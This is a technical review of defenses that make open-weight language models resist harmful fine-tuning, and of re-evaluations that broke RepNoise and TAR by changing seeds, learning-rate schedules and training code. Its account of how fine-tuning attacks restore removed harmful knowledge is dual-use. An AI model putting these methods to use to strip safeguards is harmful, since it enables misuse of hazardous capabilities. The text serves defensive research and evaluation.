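The β results are hard to interpret because the paper gives the symbol two meanings. In the loss formula, β multiplies the ascent term, and Rosati and colleagues explain in an appendix on how the method works that a small β puts less importance on raising the harmful loss. But in the caption to the β results, they describe β as controlling the amount of noise, and they also put β on the noise term in the step-by-step algorithm. In the text accompanying the results, they call α the ascent weight.

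With α = 1 and β = 0.001, the coefficient of the noise term is a thousand times that of the ascent term in the formula, but a thousandth of it in the algorithm. The conclusion that protection depends sharply on β holds either way, but a developer who wants to repeat or extend the sweep would have to check the released code to see which term to adjust.

The choice of β also affects the evidence for why RepNoise works. To test whether RepNoise removes information, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a layer's activations to predict whether a question and answer are harmful. In the main text, the probes did significantly worse on a model trained with β = 4 than on the undefended model. When the researchers repeated the test with β = 0.001, the value used for the main result, average accuracy fell by only 0.003, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.065).

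The probes found the clearest loss of information at β = 4, which gave poor protection in the sweep, and almost no loss at β = 0.001, which gave good protection. The results for β = 4 therefore cannot explain why β = 0.001 works. RepNoise may still remove kinds of information that a linear probe cannot detect.

An ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, has a similar labeling problem. Two of its rows are labeled "w/ noise" and "w/ ascent", where "w/" seems to mean "without" rather than "with". Rosati and colleagues write in the text that noise without ascent left the model worse off than no defense, and only the "w/ ascent" row, with scores from 0.74 to 0.77, fits that description.

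The "w/ noise" row would then describe ascent without noise. It scores 0.32 against the attack with the highest learning rate and 1,000 examples, but the main results give 0.77 for the same attack on a model trained without noise. The two versions may have applied ascent to different layers. However the labels are read, both rows exceed 0.7 under the strongest attack, which supports the claim that the defense needs both terms.

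Another ablation covers the mask and the layer-by-layer ascent. Here too, "w" only makes sense as "without", because the scores in the last row, "w mask + layer-wise", run from 0.36 to 0.78, which is too poor for the complete method. Read that way, the ablation shows that both components are essential.

### Three seeds

The main results all use seed 42. An appendix adds two more seeds for three of the attacks:

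| Attack | Seed 42 | Seed 7 | Seed 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Highest learning rate, 1,000 examples | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Highest learning rate, 10,000 examples | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Under the strongest attack, the average over the three seeds is 0.54, compared with 0.11 for seed 42 alone. Rosati and colleagues write that they left averages over seeds out of the main results because the method is so sensitive to the seed. That sensitivity is a reason to report the average, since a reader of the main results would otherwise take 0.12 as typical.

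Their description of these seeds does not match the table. They write that with seed 17 the defense withstood the highest learning rate for up to three epochs, and that with 10,000 examples it held at every learning rate until the model broke down. In the table, the defense fails with seed 17 at the highest learning rate for both sample sizes. They also write that it fails with seed 7 at that rate, which matches the table for 10,000 examples but not for 1,000. Elsewhere they write that the seeds "were cherry-picked". They probably left out the word "not", because the same sentence says they used the standard seed of 42 throughout, and in another passage they write that they did not optimize the seed.

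The table also does not separate the defense's seed from the attack's, and it matters which one changed. If new seeds for training the defense caused the failures, a developer could train several versions and release the one that survives testing. But if new seeds for the attack caused them, an attacker could break the released model by rerunning the attack with new seeds.

The seed results weaken the other sweeps as well, since those used only seed 42. Suppose the settings made no difference, and each of the six configurations had a one-in-three chance of surviving the strongest attack, as the three seeds suggest for the recommended one. Exactly one of the six would then survive with probability

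6 × (1/3) × (2/3)⁵ ≈ 26%

Three seeds are too few to estimate the one-in-three figure precisely, and the intermediate score at β = 0.01 suggests that β has some real effect. Still, one success among five failures is weak evidence that the recommended settings are better than their neighbors. Running every row with several seeds would have shown how much of the apparent sensitivity to learning rate, training length and β was due to chance.

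### A new search for each model

The recommended settings did not carry over to other models. Rosati and colleagues also applied RepNoise to the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and to four of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. For each of these five models, they searched a separate grid of five learning rates and six values of β, or 30 configurations per model and 150 in all.

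The best learning rate was 10⁻³ for every model. This is 50 times the rate recommended for Llama-2-7B, and doubling that recommended rate had been enough to remove the model's protection. The best β was 0.001 for the larger Llama and 0.25 for the Qwen models. Since 10⁻³ was also the highest learning rate in the grid, a higher rate might have scored better. Cooper and colleagues' advice to widen a range until performance falls would apply here.

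The winning configurations produced excellent scores under the same six attacks as before, with none of the five models above 0.12 and 17 of the 30 scores at 0.00. But Rosati and colleagues warn that a very low score often meant the attack had destroyed the model's ability to write. In their sample answers to a question about stealing corn, the larger Llama still replied in clear sentences that this would be theft. Partway through the attack, a Qwen model produced "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

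This kind of collapse does not refute the robustness claim, because a model that can no longer write falls below the ability floor u. But a search that minimizes only the harm score will favor configurations that make the model fragile, and those may also break when an ordinary user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose. The results for the five additional models include only harm scores, not the benchmarks and harmless training tasks that Rosati and colleagues used to check Llama-2-7B, so it is unclear whether the grid search found good defenses or fragile models.

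RepNoise also seems to need a model that already refuses harmful requests. On the version of Llama-2-7B without safety training, it lowered the harm score from 0.58 to 0.08 before any attack, but an attack with the highest learning rate and only 1,000 examples raised it to 0.73.

### Fragile defense or unfinished search

One reading of these sweeps is that RepNoise protects a model only within a narrow range of settings. Small changes to the learning rate, training length, β or seed brought harm back to about the level of the undefended model, and each new model needed its own search. The researchers also reported their search over defense settings using the same attack that produced the main figure of 0.12. The other five attacks and the withheld categories give some independent evidence that the defense works, but the attacks that broke it were not part of the main test.

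Rosati and colleagues are more hopeful, suggesting that "more sophisticated hyper-parameter exploration" and larger defensive datasets might be enough to produce much better defenses. The grids for the other models partly support this, because every search found a configuration with low harm scores, though broken text accounts for some of those scores. The improvement from 1,000 to 2,500 training pairs is also consistent with their suggestion.

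The search itself would be practical. By the researchers' timings, training the defense takes just under two hours on four graphics processors, and a strong attack takes another 26 minutes. A 30-cell grid with one attack per cell would take about 69 hours. The full grid of 630 combinations would take at least 60 days on the same hardware, and longer in practice because many combinations train for more than one epoch.

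A defense that is sensitive to its own settings could also still be useful, because an attacker cannot change the learning rate that the developer used. A method that works for one configuration in 100 could protect a released model if thorough attack sweeps against those exact weights kept failing. The developer would have to find that configuration and then retest it to rule out luck.

The deciding test is how the chosen weights hold up when the attacker's settings change, and its results weaken the hopeful reading. The recommended model was tuned against the strongest attack in the main test, but it failed under a higher learning rate and, in some cases, under a second epoch of attack. A wider defense search might find weights that survive those attacks too, but only if it included them.

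Readers can weigh these arguments only because Rosati and colleagues published their defense's failures. The paper's limitations section mentions the stronger attacks and the sensitivity to hyperparameters, and the appendix gives the numbers. Their NeurIPS slides show the warning "RepNoise Can be Broken!" on the page with the main results. If they had reported only seed 42 and the six attacks in the main test, outsiders would have needed to rerun the defense to find out how narrow the result was.

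### Later findings

The sweeps date from 2024, and later tests have mostly supported the pessimistic reading. RepNoise was one of the two defenses that Qi and colleagues broke using new random seeds. In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that doubling the attack's learning rate raised RepNoise's harm score from about 10% to 55%.

The lead researcher behind RepNoise reached a similar conclusion. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested ten earlier defenses, including RepNoise, and concluded that every one fails once the attacker varies the learning rate. They retrained defended models on hazardous biology questions at several learning rates, with three seeds each, and counted the steps until a model answered 60% of the questions correctly. At the lowest rate, the RepNoise model had reached only 47% after 510 steps, while an undefended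 model passed 60% after about 93. At the next higher rate, the RepNoise model needed 40 steps and the undefended model 30.

The same 2026 paper includes a mathematical limit on what further tuning could achieve for defenses that work by making harmful training converge slowly. This is close to the original aim of RepNoise, which was to make an attacker need more training steps than their budget allows. Under stated assumptions about the network, the researchers prove that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training by enlarging the model, with overhead that grows linearly with the model's size. Such a defense could still stop careless or poorly equipped users. But if it only slows training, no choice of learning rate or loss weight will protect the model from a capable attacker with the resources to train the larger version.

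## Noise size and loss weights in other defenses

RepNoise tries to turn activations on harmful text into noise, while some other defenses disturb the activations or weights and train the model to behave well anyway. Their developers also have to choose how large the disturbance should be and how much importance to give usefulness relative to safety, but the papers differ widely in how much of the search for these values they report.

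### Latent adversarial training

Researchers also call the activations inside a network its latent representations. Latent adversarial training teaches a model to stay safe while an adversary disturbs them. In general form, the developer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L_safe(θ, δ) + λ · L_useful(θ) }

The adversary adds a disturbance δ to the activations, with length ‖δ‖ at most the noise scale ε. L_safe is high when the disturbed model gives harmful answers. L_useful is high when the undisturbed model does badly on ordinary requests, and its loss weight is λ.

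Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used the method against failures that developers do not foresee. A developer may never find the prompt that triggers such a failure, but a disturbance inside the network might trigger the same behavior without that prompt. They assume that attackers cannot change the activations, so the disturbance is used only in training. Their version has no separate loss term for usefulness.

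Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, applied the idea to jailbreaks. Their training data pairs each harmful request with a refusal and a harmful answer. A training step begins by running the model on a batch of requests and adding δ to the activations for the request's tokens, at four layers spread through the network. The adversary tries to lower

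L_attack = −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))

It computes how this loss changes with δ, moves δ a short way in the direction that lowers it, and shrinks δ back to length ε if it has grown too long. With ε = 2, for instance, a δ of length 5 shrinks to two fifths of its size. After several such moves, δ stays fixed and the developer's side of the step begins. The safety loss swaps the two answers:

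L_safe = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer))

Sheshadri and colleagues add a loss on harmless requests, computed without the disturbance, and change the model's weights slightly to lower the total loss. The next batch starts with a new δ, because the old one was fitted to the old weights. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate that eight adversary moves take about two thirds of the computation.

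If ε is too small, the disturbance hardly changes the model's answers, and the procedure is effectively ordinary safety training that takes more compute. If ε is too large, the adversary can move the activations to values that no prompt could produce, and training on these may teach the model to refuse everything or make it less fluent. To reduce this risk, Casper and colleagues clip the disturbed activations to the range of the undisturbed ones in the same batch.

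The same ε can also have different effects at different layers. A disturbance of length 2 may be negligible in a layer with large activations but overwhelming in one where they are much smaller. Casper and colleagues therefore set ε to a fixed proportion of the activations' size when they compared the layers of a text classifier, but they still found it hard to interpret ε or to choose it in a principled way.

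The loss weight λ multiplies the usefulness loss, so it sets the balance between safety and usefulness in training. Suppose one model has a safety loss of 0.2 and a usefulness loss of 1.5, and another has losses of 0.6 and 1.0. With λ = 0.5 the totals are 0.95 and 1.1, so the safer model has the lower loss. With λ = 1 they are 1.7 and 1.6, so the more useful model does. If λ is very small, the model can refuse harmless requests with almost no increase in total loss. If λ is very large, the model stays close to the original and keeps its weaknesses.

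The two settings also interact. A larger ε raises the safety loss, so a λ that balanced the losses before may now be too small. A sweep that changes one setting at a time, as with RepNoise, can miss this. Comparing papers also requires checking which loss the weight multiplies. He, Lin and colleagues, who study classifiers, apply it to the adversarial loss, so raising it favors safety over usefulness.

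### The random-noise control

Training with worst-case noise might improve a model simply because training with noise helps. Random noise would take much less compute, since it requires no search for δ, so developers need to know whether worst-case noise helps more than random noise.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. For a small δ with norm ε, the loss changes by roughly ε‖g‖cos θ, where g is the gradient of the loss and θ is the angle between δ and g. An adversary can align δ with the gradient and raise the loss by about ε‖g‖. A random direction in d dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, with a cosine of around 1/√d in magnitude. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer, so random noise on one token typically has about 1/64 of the adversary's effect, and it lowers the loss as often as it raises it.

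Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, use this argument to explain why random noise gives only weak, undirected protection. But they aim to make models cope with typos and changes of topic, so the argument still needs to be tested on safety.

The test is to train some models with adversarial noise and others with random noise of the same size, across a range of ε. A single ε would not be enough, because adversarial noise might both protect more and damage the model's abilities more than random noise of equal size. A developer could then perhaps get the same result by increasing the random noise.

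The comparison therefore uses a Pareto frontier of harm against ability, which consists of the versions of a model that no other version dominates. One version dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. If every version on the frontier was trained adversarially, then for every model trained with random noise there is an adversarially trained one that is at least as safe and as able. If the frontier includes versions trained with each kind of noise, the better choice depends on how much ability the developer will give up.

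Sweeping λ alone may miss part of the frontier. For example, neither of the two models in the earlier example would dominate a third with a safety loss of 0.45 and a usefulness loss of 1.3, but no value of λ would give the third the lowest total loss. At λ = 0.8, where the first two tie at 1.4, the third's total is 1.49. Varying ε or stopping training at different points can reveal such compromises.

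Casper and colleagues ran this control. They compared training with adversarial disturbances to activations, training with random disturbances of the same size, and ordinary adversarial training, which disturbs the input or, for text, the first numerical encoding of the words. For each method, they used several values of ε and tested the model at several points in training. They had first planted backdoors (hidden responses to particular triggers) to measure how well each method removed them.

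Two of their three tasks involve classifiers. On ImageNet, a standard image-labeling task, they measured accuracy against 18 kinds of attack not used in training, and against the backdoors. Every point on every frontier came from latent adversarial training, so random noise was never the best compromise. For a model that detects descriptions of injuries in text, latent adversarial training did best where accuracy and robustness were most evenly balanced, but not along the whole frontier.

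The third task used a text generator, Llama-2-7B-chat. Casper and colleagues measured how well it predicted harmful text and backdoor responses, and counted poor prediction as success. On one dataset, preferred and rejected answers were so similar that all the results for harmful text fell roughly on a line. On the other, latent adversarial training was better than ordinary adversarial training at suppressing harmful text but worse at removing backdoors. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor more entrenched. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, so the experiment provides little evidence about the attacks that most concern developers of chat models.

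The paper's headline numbers compare latent adversarial training with ordinary adversarial training. The paper gives results for random noise only as plotted points. On ImageNet, latent adversarial training improved the area under the frontier by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for unfamiliar attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. The figure was 1.5% for backdoors triggered by natural features and about 1% for the text classifier.

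The control also limits random noise to the same size as the adversary's disturbance, which is a demanding condition. If random noise has only a small fraction of the adversary's effect at that size, a fair search for the best random-noise defense would include much larger values of ε. Casper and colleagues also chose which layer to disturb by looking for high accuracy and robustness, but the layer sweep they present covers only latent adversarial training, so random noise might do better at another layer. Their control shows that the direction of the disturbance matters at a given size, but not that random noise would be inadequate at every size.

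### Where later papers got their settings

As a different control, Sheshadri and colleagues compared an adversary that pushes the model toward a specific harmful answer with one that only pushes it away from refusing. Training against the second gave similar or slightly worse protection against most attacks, and much worse protection against two of them. This comparison isolates the effect of giving the adversary a target, but both adversaries search for the worst disturbance, so it doesn't show how much protection random noise could give.

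Their results for Llama-3-8B illustrate how to read a frontier. The table gives scores on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and average attack success, graded by StrongREJECT. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. In the other two attacks, a program rewrites the request or searches for text to append to it.

| Version | MMLU | Prefilling | Rewritten request | Appended text |
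|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.638 | 0.488 | 0.089 | 0.197 |
| Refusal training | 0.639 | 0.135 | 0.143 | 0.039 |
| Refusal and adversarial training | 0.613 | 0.068 | 0.033 | 0.009 |

The adversarially trained model is safer against all three attacks but scores 0.026 lower on MMLU, so it is not better than refusal training on every measure. Another choice of ε or λ might have recovered the lost ability, or refusal training with a different loss weight might have given some of the same protection. The last row combines disturbances to the inner layers and the encoded words, so the gain does not come from the inner layers alone.

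Sheshadri and colleagues write that they chose ε by a hyperparameter sweep in every experiment. They do not show the harm and ability scores for the values they rejected, so readers cannot tell whether nearby values would work about as well. They do warn that the method is hard to tune and that the dataset, the layers and the size of the disturbance strongly influence the results.

For jailbreaks, they added the safety and usefulness losses without weighting them, which is equivalent to λ = 1. With Llama 2, the usefulness loss measured how badly the model predicted good answers. With Llama 3, it measured how far the model's predictions had moved from the original model's, which is zero at the start of training because the two are still identical. Setting λ = 1 therefore balances safety and usefulness differently for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

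In another experiment, they added an adversary to an existing unlearning method, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. They kept RMU's published weight of 1,200 on the loss term that preserves other activations. The adversary lowered the score on hazardous cybersecurity questions from 0.284 to 0.244, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing, but it also lowered scores on two tests of general ability, MMLU by 1.2 percentage points and AGIEval by 2.1. Plain RMU with a smaller weight might have given a similar trade-off. After a brief attempt to retrain the hazardous biology knowledge, the biology scores were 0.503 without the adversary and 0.430 with it. This difference could be due to chance, since the standard errors over three seeds were 0.058 and 0.074.

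Some later papers take their settings from earlier ones. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) perturbs layer 4 of Llama-2-7B because that was the best configuration in Casper and colleagues' work. They found it through a search aimed at suppressing harmful text and backdoors, so the best layer for studying refusals could be different.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, use latent adversarial training to stop a language model from repeating confidential documents word for word. They list one configuration for all three of their applications, with ε = 2, eight adversary moves, and four loss weights (three set to 1 and one to 0.5). Only the layers differ between models. They describe no search for these values. The values may still work well, and Duddu and He report that general ability fell by less than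 six percentage points. But the same ε can be a large disturbance in one model and a small one in another, so the models may not have received equally strong training.

### Sweeping the strength of a steering vector

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, published a much fuller sweep for a related defense, preventative steering. It protects a model that has to train on data with an unwanted trait, such as answers written in an "evil" persona. During training, the developer adds a fixed vector v to the activations at one layer:

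h̃ = h + εv

The vector is the difference between the model's average activations on evil and non-evil answers, so adding it temporarily makes the model more evil. If the vector is strong enough, the model becomes more evil than the training data, and training pushes the weights away from the trait. The developer then removes the vector. Grant and colleagues found that this push on the weights accounts for only part of the protection.

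To test whether the defense also blocks harmless learning, they put all the evil answers in capital letters. A selective defense should block the evil persona but still let the model learn to write in capitals. They trained the text generator Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at eight strengths. An automated judge rated the answers from 0 to 100 on how evil and how coherent they were, and a program counted the capitals.

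| Strength ε | Evil score | Coherence | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no defense) | 93.2 | 80.3 | 98.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 79.8 | 99.2% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 79.1 | 96.5% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 78.7 | 80.5% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 82.6 | 57.9% |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 85.6 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 86.8 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 90.5 | 4.1% |
| 9 | 1.4 | 89.3 | 11.0% |

Stronger steering reduces the share of capitals, a drawback that a developer who checked only coherence would miss, because coherence rises over most of the range. Between strengths of 1.5 and 2.5, the evil score falls by 24 points while the share of capitals falls by 59. At a strength of 100, however, coherence collapses. The judge rated one sample answer, a string of code fragments, 0 for both evil and coherence.

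The version at 9 is less evil than the one at 6 and learned slightly more of the style, so a sweep that stopped at 6 would have missed the better setting. The difference in style may be due to chance, however, because the published error bars cover variation between answers but not between training runs.

Grant and colleagues chose a strength of 2 to match the style learning of a rival defense. They used one set of questions to choose the strength and another for the reported scores. They fixed this rule before seeing its outcome, but an earlier version of their work used 1.5 without giving a reason. Choosing the strength that best fit the training data would have given a lower value. With evil data in ordinary type, the prediction loss was lowest at 0.75, but even at a strength of 1 the trained model still had an evil score of 63.3.

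They also ran a version of the random-noise control. The model kept 98% of the evil score it reached without a defense when they used a random vector of the same length, and 95% when they used a vector for flattery. The direction mattered at that size, as in Casper and colleagues' experiment, although that experiment's control used random disturbances of the activations rather than a single fixed direction.

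Further searches varied the adapter's rank and the layer that receives the vector. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed, and a higher rank lets training make more complex changes. Grant and colleagues report that the rank affects how much of the trait the model picks up. Each search again changed only one setting and held the others at layer 20, rank 64 and a strength of 2.

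The chosen settings did not guarantee protection elsewhere. On Llama-3.1-8B, the closest match found left an evil score of 55.8, compared with 0.9 for the rival defense. Changing the general instructions given to the defended Qwen model at test time also had a large effect, lowering its evil score from 33.3 to 4.8, about as much as raising the strength from 2 to 6 did in the sweep.

### Noise on the weights

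Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a model and takes a majority vote among their answers. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*, use it against backdoors planted in a model before the user downloads it. They add noise to the last ten layers while fine-tuning the model, then make 20 noisy copies for the vote. They also alter the input text at random, mostly in places where a trigger seems likely.

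The noise scale here is σ, the spread of the random changes to the weights. If σ is too small, the copies of the model are nearly identical and all respond to the trigger, but if it is too large, they make mistakes on ordinary text. One test compared the defense with and without weight noise, keeping the changes to the text in both cases. Averaged over five seeds, the noise lowered attack success on a sentiment classifier from 51.1% to 45.1% under one backdoor attack and from 27.9% to 18.6% under another. Under the first attack, accuracy on clean text fell only from 82.5% to 82.4%.

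He and colleagues set σ to 0.01 and call it the variance, but their formula for Gaussian noise uses σ for the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. The typical change to a weight is 0.1 if σ is the variance and 0.01 if it is the standard deviation. This tenfold difference is wider than their sweep over σ, from 0.005 to 0.04, so a developer who picked the wrong reading would add noise outside the tested range.

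The method also has a proof that, under stated assumptions, the vote stays correct if a trigger changes no more than a certain share of the words. The formula for that share includes the probability of altering the text but not the noise scale σ, which matters only through its effect on the votes. Developers therefore can't choose σ directly from the proof and still need a sweep.

All these experiments test classifiers, and even the language model LLaMA3-8B only assigns labels such as "positive" or "toxic". A majority vote works when 20 copies choose among a few labels, but copies of a chatbot will usually all write different answers. Neither the proof nor the best σ applies to open-ended text.

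### Removing concepts from image generators

Image generators present a similar tradeoff. Developers can train a diffusion model to forget a concept, such as nudity, but attackers can often find unusual prompts that bring it back. AdvUnlearn, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, trains against such prompts. In each round, an adversary looks for a prompt c\* that recovers the concept from the current model, within a limit on how much it may alter the original wording. The developer then updates the model to lower

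L_erase(θ, c\*) + γ · L_retain(θ)

L_erase is high if the prompt still produces the concept. L_retain measures how far the model's predictions on a set of unrelated prompts have moved from the original model's. The loss weight γ has the same role as λ in latent adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues added the second term because adversarial training without it noticeably damaged image quality. If γ is too small, the model forgets the concept but also generates other images poorly. If it is too large, the model stays so close to the original that adversarial prompts can still recover the concept. The right value also depends on the unrelated prompts used in the retention term. If some of these prompts involve the forgotten concept, the term counteracts the erasure, so Zhang and colleagues used a language model to filter out such prompts.

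They also found that training the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, worked better than training the network that generates the image. The tradeoff therefore depends on which part is trained as well as on γ, much as it depends on the choice of layer in latent adversarial training. As in any defense sweep, each value of γ needs a new search for adversarial prompts.

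## Rerunning published defenses with different attack settings

Developers usually test a defense before publishing it, using attack settings they choose. In a re-evaluation, other researchers test the same defended model but vary the attack or the scoring. Using the same model rules out a badly built copy as the cause of a failure. This works only if the developers release the weights they tested, which they did not always do in the early disputes over image classifiers.

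### Logit pairing

An image classifier computes a score called a logit for each label and picks the label with the highest logit. In 2018 Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed several defenses that add a penalty on the logits during training. Adversarial logit pairing penalizes differences between the logits for an image and those for a copy altered to fool the classifier. Logit squeezing penalizes large logits.

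Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) used projected gradient descent as their main test in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. This attack alters the image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error, while keeping the total change within a limit. They ran a grid search over two of its settings, the size and number of the steps, and then added restarts from new random starting points. The table gives accuracy under attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training, the standard defense, trains the classifier on attacked images.

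| Model | Default attack | After grid search | With 10,000 restarts as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training and logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

Logit squeezing had given the classifier's error many small peaks where the attack got stuck. For some images, only a few of the 10,000 starting points led to a wrong label. Switching to a different attack with a single group of settings left accuracy at 54.1%, a smaller drop than tuning the original attack caused.

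The same search left the adversarially trained model at 88%, so it did not break every defense. It also reversed the ranking of adversarial training with and without logit pairing. Adding logit pairing gained 1.4 points under the default attack but lost 2.3 under the strongest, although with 1,000 test images the loss could be due to chance.

Kannan and colleagues had not released their logit squeezing models, so Mosbach and colleagues trained their own. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested released weights for a classifier of everyday photographs with a claimed accuracy of 27.9% under attack. With more attack steps, its accuracy fell to 0.6%. The developers accepted this result but replied that the 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues also found that the defense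 slowed the attack, which needed more steps than it did against an undefended model. The original test had stopped too early to show this.

### TAR and its 28 attacks

Qi and colleagues applied the same approach to language models. They chose RepNoise and tampering attack resistance (TAR) because both teams of developers had defined their threat models and said what would count as failure. They used the released weights, ran only fine-tuning attacks, and checked their versions of the code with both teams.

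Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built TAR by training a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They start with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then look for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of { λ₁ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ) }

At each step, the developer fine-tunes copies of the model as an attacker would and measures L_resist on the attacked copies. E is the average over those attacks, and L_retain measures the loss of ordinary ability. Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a whole attack may take too much compute, so TAR treats the attack as adding a fixed change Δ to the weights. It computes the gradient of L_resist at θ + Δ and uses that gradient to update θ.

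For hazardous knowledge, L_resist is low when the attacked model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens. Tamirisa and colleagues chose this over maximizing the attacker's loss because, when they tried that, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps, but it stayed low at later steps.

They measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark on which guessing scores 25%. After attack, the TAR model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model and between 61.3% and 66.0% for four other safeguards. The original TAR paper, as Qi and colleagues quote it, reported tests against 28 attacks and claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. The 2025 version refers to 26 attacks and "hundreds of steps".

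All 28 attacks in the biology test were variations on standard fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues point out, so the coverage was narrower than it may sound. Twenty used the same dataset with different learning rates, optimizers, schedules, batch sizes and ways of updating the weights, and the other eight used three more datasets. TAR's developers had also added some attacks during the project because these broke earlier versions of the defense. That is a good way to improve a defense, but those attacks were not an independent test of the final version.

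The TAR paper's main results average over all 28 attacks, which can hide a failure. The paper reports that two of the attacks, which trained a small adapter instead of the full weights, largely broke the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's accuracy at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 28%, close to random guessing, but an attacker who tries both kinds of fine-tuning gets 65%.

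### The same attacks with new seeds

It was unclear from RepNoise's own seed results whether the failures came from new seeds for the defense or for the attack. Qi and colleagues separated these two causes by leaving the defended weights unchanged. The original code presented the attacker's examples in a fixed order and always took the model's most likely next token, so repeating an attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

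The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two highest of the three learning rates in the original test, the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker could therefore break the released model by repeating the developers' attack a few times.

For TAR, Qi and colleagues reran three of the developers' attacks with five seeds each. Before any attack, the defended model scored about 25% on the biology questions, compared with about 71% for the undefended model. According to the TAR paper, two of these attacks recovered no knowledge and the third raised the score to about 45%. These figures also fell within the range of scores from the reruns, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60%.

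Picking the best of five runs biases the score upward, but that cannot explain a 35-point rise. The test has 1,273 questions, so the standard error of a score near 60% is only about 1.4 points.

A software problem may have hidden how much the attack results varied by chance. TAR's code was meant to shuffle the examples, but Qi and colleagues found that a library could restore the fixed order or replace the user's seed with its own default. A developer who entered five different seeds might therefore have run the same attack five times.

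Testing with five seeds can still miss a weakness, because an attack that succeeds in 20% of runs will fail in all five 33% of the time. Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst result over several seeds, since developers cannot control which seeds an attacker uses. The 2025 TAR paper instead averages over seeds, which makes the figures more stable but hides attacks that work only occasionally.

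### New code and a new schedule

Qi and colleagues then replaced each team's fine-tuning code with a widely used open-source trainer. Against RepNoise, the attack became more consistent and made the defended model as harmful as the undefended one.

The original attack code also had a bug. Harmful fine-tuning should train the model to predict only the answer, but this code also trained it to predict the question and the padding, which is meaningless tokens added to make all the texts in a batch equally long. The bug may have made the original attack weaker than expected from its learning rate and number of examples. The rerun does not isolate the bug's effect, because Qi and colleagues also changed the method for selecting words in the model's answers to the test questions.

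They also found that 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the data used to train and attack RepNoise, which could have affected the results. They built new attack and test sets with no shared examples and reran the attacks. The defended and undefended models again ended up about equally harmful, so the overlap does not explain the defense's failure.

The open-source trainer also made attacks on TAR more reliable, as did a new learning-rate schedule (the rule for changing the learning rate during training). One of the developers' attacks gave widely varying results and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues changed only its schedule, it consistently recovered most of the hazardous knowledge with about the same amount of compute. TAR's developers had varied the schedule in their own tests, but none of their 28 attacks used this one.

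### Why TAR depended on the attacker's optimizer

To find out why the schedule mattered, Qi and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss at every step. In two of the developers' attacks, the gradients were extremely large at first and the loss jumped. They suspect that these gradients changed the weights so much that the model stopped working properly. A broken model scores close to chance on the biology test, as a protected one does. With the new schedule, the early steps were stable, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the model regained the knowledge.

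TAR's protection thus came partly from making the attacker's training unstable. That is a weak basis for a security claim, because the attacker chooses the optimizer and schedule, and stabilizing training is a routine part of machine learning. An attack that ruins the model through unstable training provides little evidence about what a better-tuned attack would do.

The early jump resembles what Tamirisa and colleagues saw when they simply maximized the attacker's loss. They changed L_resist to avoid this, and in their plots the new version kept working throughout the simulated attacks. But some attacks in the rerun produced a similar reaction in the released model.

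Circuit breakers are a defense that disrupts a model's activations when it begins to produce harmful text. Researchers who re-evaluated this defense in 2024 also found that it offered much less protection after they adjusted the attack's settings.

### Removed or only hidden

Qi and colleagues also tested whether the defenses had removed harmful information, as their developers intended. If the information is gone, training on unrelated data should not bring it back. After fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its hazardous knowledge after training on text that the developers had wanted it to retain.

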